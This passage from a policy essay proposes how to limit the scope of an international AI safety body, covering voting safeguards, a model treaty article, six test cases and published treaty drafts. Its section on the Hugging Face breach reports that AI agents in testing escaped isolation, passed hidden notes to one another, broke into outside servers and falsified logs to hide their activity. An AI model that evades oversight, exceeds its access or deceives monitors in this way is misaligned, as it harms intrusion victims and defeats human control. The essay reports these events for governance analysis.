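Members can use the rule in the last row to get around the other three. For example, a resolution could "clarify" loss of control to include the loss of public control over online information, and fund a staff report on it. If 16 members abstain or are absent, the resolution could pass by 23 votes to 21, even with the United States and China both against it. The body would then be working on online content without a treaty amendment or any ratification.

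The treaty therefore has to require the amendment majority for any decision that gives the body a new subject, whether members call it a resolution, a work plan or a budget line. Supporters of the resolution would reply that their subject isn't new, so members also need a rule for deciding whether a subject is new. The UN Security Council faced this problem because its veto doesn't apply to procedural questions. Its permanent members claimed a second veto over whether a question was procedural, and in 1948 the Soviet Union used both to stop an inquiry into the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. An AI treaty could give the United States and China the same two vetoes over new programmes, rules and spending. The vetoes should not apply to inspections that the treaty already authorises, or either country could block an inspector by calling the visit a new subject.

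### What each safeguard costs

High amendment thresholds protect the minority that joined on the original terms. They also make it harder to correct mistakes, and members who can't change a text are tempted to reinterpret it. The World Bank reinterpreted its charter for three decades under one of the highest amendment thresholds of any international organisation.

A veto gives a great power the assurance it needs to join, but smaller members have to accept permanent inequality. It can also protect the guilty, as Russia's veto did over chemical attacks in Syria. A veto over adding subjects to the mandate is much easier to defend than a veto over the body's findings.

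A consensus rule gives every member the power to block an expansion of the mandate. At the World Trade Organization, even an agreement that binds only the members who sign it cannot be added if any member objects. At a 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi, more than 120 of the 164 members wanted to add an agreement on investment procedures, but India and South Africa blocked it, arguing that investment was outside the organisation's mandate. This frustrated most members, but consensus rules are meant to let a few members stop an expansion that most want. An AI body could require consensus to add new subjects and use ordinary majorities for daily work.

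The IAEA's security work grew through voluntary funding, and rules on such funding would close that route. Since 2013 the WHO's assembly has approved its entire budget, including the parts that donors will pay for, so a donor can't openly fund a programme that members have not approved. Donors can still choose which approved programmes to support and leave the rest underfunded. A stricter treaty would let the body accept gifts only for its general budget. Some donors would then give nothing, which matters because testing models is expensive.

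Independent review of scope works best when the reviewer's decision binds the organisation. In 2000 the European Union's court struck down a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising. Germany had argued that the EU's power to improve its common market didn't include a general power over health, and the judges agreed that banning advertisements in cinemas and on café parasols did little for trade. The EU passed a narrower ban in 2003, which the court upheld. The United States and China are unlikely to accept a court whose rulings bind them, since neither recognises the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. They might accept a small panel that publishes an opinion before each vote on new work. If the panel found that the subject was new, the vote would require the higher majority. The panel would need its own staff and full access to documents. The CCF's experience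 suggests that members may later try to restrict that access.

An expiry date makes governments decide again whether they want an organisation, but it does not stop them from expanding its mandate. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, had a limited term from soon after the G7 countries founded it in 1989. The deadlines led to regular reviews, but the member governments liked the FATF and renewed it several times, twice for eight years. They also kept giving it more to do. In October 2001, in the middle of a term, they added the financing of terrorism, and in 2012 they added the financing of weapons of mass destruction to its standards. In 2019 they made its mandate open-ended.

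A deadline can also end work that is still needed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 before the two countries had agreed on a successor. If an AI body had a similar end date, both great powers could demand concessions at every renewal. It would be safer to make the core mandate permanent and let any added subject lapse after, say, five years unless members approve it again by the same majority.

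A right to leave when the scope changes gives the majority a reason to be careful about changing it. Under the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, a state could refuse an amendment but then ceased to be a member. This protects a state's freedom, but the organisation can lose members, and a government that wanted to escape inspection could use a trivial change as an excuse to leave. It would be better to let a member refuse the new subject while remaining bound by all its existing duties. The panel could decide whether the scope had changed.

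None of these safeguards is enough alone, but adopting all of them could leave the body unable to act. The most useful combination is probably a high voting threshold for resolutions and budgets as well as amendments, a panel with access to documents, and a ban on gifts for unapproved work. Expiry dates and exit rights add less, because they take effect only after the body has begun to change.

### Do narrow organisations stay narrow?

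In *The Basic Set-Up*, a chapter of their book on international organisations, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) distinguish organisations by how precisely the founding contract states their purpose, by who may join, and by how many policy fields they cover. A task-specific organisation such as the IAEA has a defined job, while a general-purpose one such as the EU has an open-ended contract that lets its members take up almost any problem they share.

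The figures go back to *Patterns of international organization* (Lenz, Bezuijen and colleagues, 2014), which assembled data on 72 organisations from 1950 to 2010. The later book extends the set to 76 and tracks how many of 25 policy areas each organisation deals with over time. It finds that organisations with open-ended contracts tended to add policy areas, while those with specific contracts mostly stayed close to where they began. This supports the idea that a precise founding text is associated with a stable scope.

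It is weaker evidence that the text causes the stability. Governments write precise contracts when they want little from an organisation, and they may continue to want little afterwards. Open-ended organisations also tend to bring together neighbouring countries with a sense of community, such as the members of the EU, which would probably have expanded their cooperation under any text. Part of the contrast also follows from how the two types are defined, since the breadth of an organisation's policies helps determine its type.

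The count of policy areas is also coarse. It misses new functions within an existing policy area, so the OPCW's 2018 decision to identify attackers would not change its score. The IAEA counts as task-specific even though it works on cancer and plastic pollution. Beijing or Washington would worry about this kind of growth in an AI body. The data also end in 2010, before any government had proposed such a body. They suggest that a closed list is a sensible choice, but the history of the World Bank's clause is a better guide to how written limits weaken.

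### Meeting a danger nobody listed

The main drawback of a closed list is that it may omit the most serious danger of 2035, and strict amendment rules make that omission harder to correct. If adding a danger required the votes of 40 of the 60 members and only 39 were in favor, the body could not act on it, even as a catastrophe developed.

The limits on expanding the mandate would apply only to adding subjects. A new technique for building a pathogen, or a new way for an agent to escape its operator, would already fall under weapons uplift or loss of control, and staff could update their tests without asking anyone. The treaty could also let members add a subject for one year in an emergency if two-thirds of them agreed, including the United States and China, but the addition would lapse unless members then amended the treaty. Governments can act quickly when they are frightened, as they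 did when they adopted two conventions after Chernobyl.

Members can also act outside the body. If most of them wanted to deal with a danger that the United States or China refused to list, they could sign a separate agreement with its own staff and budget. This would be slower and would duplicate some work, but it would not give either country a reason to leave a body that both had accepted.

The objection is still partly right. If an American or Chinese company caused the new danger, its government might veto the emergency addition for that reason. A body with looser rules could vote to investigate even if that government voted against it, but only that government could give it access to the company.

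## A model scope article tested on six cases

The article below is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and negotiators would change its numbers. Six cases follow to test its wording, because a scope clause can read well and still produce the wrong result when applied.

### The illustrative article

1. Purpose. The Organisation's only purpose is to help its members prevent the harms that paragraphs 2 and 3 describe.
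2. Risks. The Organisation shall deal with these risks and no others:
   - weapons uplift, where an AI system makes people materially more able than public sources would to build or use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon
   - loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and no responsible person can reliably correct or stop it
   - autonomous cyberattack, where an AI system damages or disables computers without meaningful human oversight (gaining access to information, copying it or publishing it is not a cyberattack)
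3. Harm threshold. A listed risk falls within the mandate if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people in a single event, or cuts off an essential service to more than 100,000 people for over three days. It also does so if a test that members have approved shows that an AI system could cause such harm. Members shall report near misses too. A near miss is an event in which an AI system gets past the limits its operator meant to set and reaches the internet or another organisation's computers without permission.
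4. Functions. The Organisation may approve tests for the listed risks, run them, collect and share reports, investigate how an AI system caused harm, and train officials in these tasks. It has no other powers except those it strictly needs for this work. It may inspect a site only under a protocol that the member concerned has ratified, and never because of a near miss alone.
5. Exclusions. Except to find out whether an AI system gives weapons uplift, the Organisation shall not judge what people or AI systems say. It shall not treat public order or the security of any government as a risk in itself, whatever consequences a member predicts.
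6. Same limits for all work. Paragraphs 1 to 5 bind every resolution, budget, programme, gift and staff instruction. Any member may refer a case or proposal to a Scope Panel, which shall see all documents and publish an opinion. If the Panel finds that the subject is new, members may proceed only under paragraph 7.
7. Adding a risk. Members may add a risk only by amending paragraph 2, with the votes of two-thirds of all members, including the United States and China. In an emergency the same majority may add a risk for one year, once.

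| Part | Reason | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lawyers can infer new powers from a broad purpose. | "Safe and beneficial AI" would attract more members but exclude almost nothing. |
| Risks | Governments know what they are accepting when they join. | Adding "comparable risks" would let the body respond sooner to a new danger, and to much else. |
| Harm threshold | The body can act on a test result before anyone dies. | A much higher death toll would keep out more ordinary accidents. |
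| Functions | Each government decides whether to admit inspectors. | A general power to "take necessary measures" would be quicker in a crisis. |
| Exclusions | Testers who can ask a model about pathogens can also ask it about politics. | A closed list alone would be shorter, but a member could then call a rumour a weapon. |
| Same limits for all work | Members could otherwise add by resolution or donation what they had failed to add by amendment. | Limits on members' duties alone would be easier to agree on, as in Dubai. |
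| Adding a risk | The two countries that the body needs most keep control over what they joined. | A two-thirds vote without vetoes would treat members equally. |

Some governments might prefer a trigger based on AI capabilities. The appeal that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 asks UN members to explore an institution that would convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Such a trigger would apply earlier than a death threshold, but without a list of risks it could cover skill at persuasion as easily as skill with pathogens. The model article therefore uses capability only as evidence of a listed risk.

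### A model that helps novices towards a biological weapon

Suppose testers find that people with no training in biology get much further towards a biological weapon with a certain model than with a search engine. The model hasn't hurt anyone, but it falls within the mandate because weapons uplift is on the list and an approved test shows that the harm could pass the threshold. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University makes a similar argument about hacking, that the release of a capable enough model changes the danger before any reportable incident occurs, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

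This case also shows why paragraph 5 begins with an exception. Testers have to read a model's answers to find out whether they help, and those answers are content. A flat ban on judging what AI systems say, like the ITU's sentence, would have blocked the body's most important test.

Members approve the test in advance, and the staff run it. The developer's government can ask the Scope Panel whether the staff tested only for weapons uplift, but not whether the result was right. The body can then only report its findings to its members, because it has no power to withdraw a model.

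Governments have that power at home. In June 2026, after reports that users could bypass a model's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. If the model were open, governments could only tighten controls elsewhere, such as on laboratories and their suppliers.

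### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to the spring. During training, OpenAI had cut many of its agents off from the internet and from one another. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. On 26 May, an agent used the same server to reach the internet.

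One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with the server's failure in early July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the agents' messages, and restarted a set of hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages. Many were stuck on problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and they looked for answers elsewhere. They found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials, exploited unknown flaws in the company's software and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

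Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. The agents had obtained some private data, but they had not killed anyone or cut off an essential service.

The breach doesn't count as a cyberattack under the illustrative article, because the agents mainly gained access and copied information. Loss of control is a closer fit. The agents were acting outside human direction, and nobody at OpenAI stopped them for more than a week, though the company was able to once it noticed. Under either category, the harm was far below the threshold. Without a rule on near misses, the body would have had no role in an event that OpenAI calls a "warning shot" and that the UN's scientific panel, as quoted by Biometric Update, called "one of the clearest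 real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control.

Under the rule, a report would have been due after 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. It might have helped, because other companies could have checked their own servers for the same behaviour. But the rule works only if the company tells its government. Triolo told VOA that before Washington and Beijing could notify each other, both would need domestic systems requiring companies to report. In this case the warning had not even reached the right people inside OpenAI, which missed several signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

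A report should therefore begin with the first escape. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the signs from May. The victim's government should also be able to file a report. Australia could then have reported the OpenAI agent that reached non-public files on a government health statistics site, whether or not the United States did.

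Near misses could be used to expand the mandate, since almost anything can look like a step towards disaster. The article therefore defines a near miss by facts about computers, and a near miss permits only a report. Aviation offers some support for separating reports from enforcement. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential accounts of close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them. An AI body that followed each report with an inspection would soon get fewer reports.

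The same definition would narrow what the US–China incident channel covers. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Under the illustrative article, an intrusion would count if an AI system had got past its operator's limits, but the theft and the crash would not count on their own.

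### A cyberattack on hospitals in three countries

An AI system disables hospital computers in three countries, and the hospitals turn patients away for five days. If the hospitals serve more than 100,000 people, the attack passes the threshold even if nobody can prove that it caused a death. The number of countries makes no difference, because the article lists autonomous cyberattack as a shared danger wherever it occurs.

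It is harder to tell whether a person was in charge. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks, according to VOA. The article covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, and on the first day the victims can't tell which kind they are facing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

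The staff therefore need to investigate before they know whether the case falls within the body's mandate. A sensible rule would let them presume that nobody was supervising the system until someone identifies a person who understood the attack and could have stopped it. A government that wanted the body to drop the case would then have to name that person, and if the person was its own officer, it would be admitting to an attack on hospitals. Criminals are also unlikely to come forward, so the investigation would usually continue.

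The article lets the staff establish how an AI system caused the harm but not which government was responsible. If the evidence points to a human attacker, the staff must pass it on and close the file. Members could still take the matter to the UN Security Council, ask one another's police for help or impose sanctions.

### Rumours, riots and 60 deaths

AI-generated videos claim that a religious minority has poisoned a town's water, and 60 people die in the riots that follow. If the only test were a threshold of 50 deaths, the mandate would cover the riots. The body would have to decide whether the videos were false, whether they caused the riots and whether their makers should have been allowed to post them. This would make it a content regulator, and a government facing protests could ask it to rule on other videos.

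The case falls outside the list of risks. The videos gave nobody a weapon of mass destruction, they disabled no computers, and the system that made them did what its users asked. The staff can reject the case on those facts without watching the videos. If a member objects, the Scope Panel applies the same test and can use paragraph 5 to answer the argument that the rumours will soon lead to war.

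In a less comfortable variation, an agent escapes its operator, nobody can stop it, and it posts the videos itself. Loss of control is on the list and 60 people are dead, so the case now falls within the mandate. The staff may examine how the agent escaped and why nobody could shut it down, but they may not classify the videos or recommend rules about rumours, even though the relatives of the dead would probably care more about the videos.

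Singapore's broader proposal would treat the original case differently. In September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he named three kinds of risk: loss of control, weapons capable of mass destruction or disruption, and "economic, social and political upheaval". Riots are clearly social upheaval. His list is reasonable for a convention under which states discuss and cooperate, but inspectors using it would have to make political judgments.

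Without going through the body, the country where the riots took place can use its own law to prosecute the people who incited them and ask platforms to remove the videos. It can also seek help from its neighbours or raise the subject at the UN's Global Dialogue.

### An influence campaign before an election

Three weeks before an election, thousands of AI-run accounts pretend to be local voters. The government suspects a foreign power and asks the body to investigate. The request fails on both the list and the threshold, and paragraph 5 expressly excludes it. The staff would refuse it. The government could appeal to the Scope Panel but would lose.

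This is a real drawback of a narrow mandate. A small democracy may have no laboratory able to trace the accounts, and the body's staff might find the work easy. But the government in office is competing in the election, and if it can ask an international body to examine suspicious political accounts, it can ask about its opponents' accounts too. The government would do better to get technical help from allies, publish its evidence, and expel diplomats if it is confident about who was responsible. European governments could also use the AI Act's rules on manipulation against the company whose model ran the accounts.

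If someone later shows that the accounts belonged to agents that had broken out of a company's test system, the escape would be a near miss, and the body could share a report about how it happened. The report should leave out the candidates' names.

### A request to list a foreign open model

A member asks the body to list a foreign open model as a threat to state security. The member says the model teaches users to evade censorship and insults the country's founders. The Scope Panel could reject the request in a page, because state security isn't a listed risk, the exclusions rule it out, and the body has no power to keep a list of forbidden models.

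The member could then file a second request, alleging that the same model gives weapons uplift. The staff must take this seriously even if they suspect the motive, because the allegation may be true. They run the approved test, which contains no questions about censorship or history, and publish a result about weapons only. If the model passes, the member gets nothing it can use against the model. If the model fails, the member may ban it on legitimate safety grounds and also welcome the ban as censorship, which no drafting can prevent.

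Members could stop a government from filing such requests every month by limiting how often the body tests the same version of a model without new evidence. The government can still block the model at home without international permission. The article denies it only an international finding to show other countries or the companies that host the model.

### How published treaty drafts define their scope

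The most detailed published draft comes from MIRI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty led by the United States and China. Its purpose is narrower than that of the illustrative article, because it addresses only one danger, an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Rumours, elections and state security fall far outside that purpose. So does AI that helps a novice make a weapon, although Scher and colleagues expect a halt in AI development to reduce misuse as well.

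The powers are much broader. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American laws' threshold and slightly below what developers used for near-leading models in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to sit in monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable. These rules would almost certainly have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI could not have trained the model behind it. Under the illustrative article, the breach would only be reported.

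Parts of the draft's scope can change without an amendment. The draft defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially raise the risk of superintelligence, including early steps, and allows the treaty's technical body to elaborate and modify that definition. The head of that body could change the computing limits or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if delay would endanger security. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for this speed, since a new training method could make a fixed limit useless. They concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and say it should not cover programs such as spellcheckers.

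This flexibility would probably draw the body deeper into AI research, not into speech. The article on training has a more worrying gap, because it doesn't limit the grounds on which inspectors may refuse a run. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each monitored run in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes. A Chinese inspector could hold up a model because of its answers about Taiwan, or an American one because of its answers about diversity, without admitting it. The developer must also let the technical body's staff see all the training data, and that body must pass everything it learns to the two governments. Requiring inspectors to give reasons tied to superintelligence would close much of this gap.

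The draft's article on force is tighter. It lets members sabotage or destroy dangerous AI facilities as a last resort, but forbids them to use this as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a regime or taking resources. A member that acts must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. A narrower treaty could limit inspections in the same way, by naming the forbidden purposes, including the control of speech, and requiring a written reason for each one.

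A related version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence, gives other countries more say. Under its Article III, a conference of all members would adopt and revise the annexes on the Executive Council's recommendation. This is closer to the OPCW's arrangement and would suit small states better than a council of two.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It covers chips that could be used to build AI above a "Danger Threshold", which is a fairly firm limit. The preamble is looser, because it calls for cooperation to prevent "catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence" but also mentions economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. Drafters tend to be less careful with preambles, but judges use them to work out what a treaty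 is for, so a lawyer who wanted the body to work on unemployment would cite that wording first.

### A checklist for judging a draft

- Does the draft require both a listed route to harm and a minimum amount of harm?
- Can officials apply the definition before anyone has died?
- Can they decide whether an event is covered without judging what someone said?
- If the draft excludes content, does it still allow tests for weapons uplift?
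- What must members report when nothing terrible has happened, and what may the body do with the report?
- Do the limits bind resolutions, budgets, gifts and staff as well as members' duties?
- Must an inspector who refuses approval give a reason, and does the treaty limit the reasons?
- Which definitions can officials change on their own, and when do those changes expire?
- Who settles a dispute about scope, and can they see every document?
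- Does the preamble promise more than the articles allow?

Negotiators could also give the six cases to the American and Chinese delegations separately and compare the answers before anyone signs. If the two sides disagree about whether the article covers the riot, they have not agreed on a mandate, even if they accept the same wording.

### Signs of slippage in the first five years

The earliest signs that the mandate is widening would probably appear in routine paperwork. Staff might add an "other" box to the incident form, and within a year or two it might account for a tenth of all reports. The annual report might begin with the total number of AI incidents in the world instead of the number that fit the mandate's list. Test sets might come to include a few political questions.

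A later sign might be a donor paying for a post that appears in no approved programme. Members might also pass a resolution to "clarify" a listed risk without asking the Scope Panel, or leave vacancies on the Panel unfilled. Inspectors might start visiting companies after near misses. Any one of these could be innocent, but two or three in the same year would justify a formal review of the body's scope.

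A lack of work is also a warning sign that the mandate may widen. If the body has not tested a leading American or Chinese model by its fifth year, its staff will have budgets to defend and little to show for them, and they will find it hard to keep refusing members' requests for help with deepfakes, jobs and elections.
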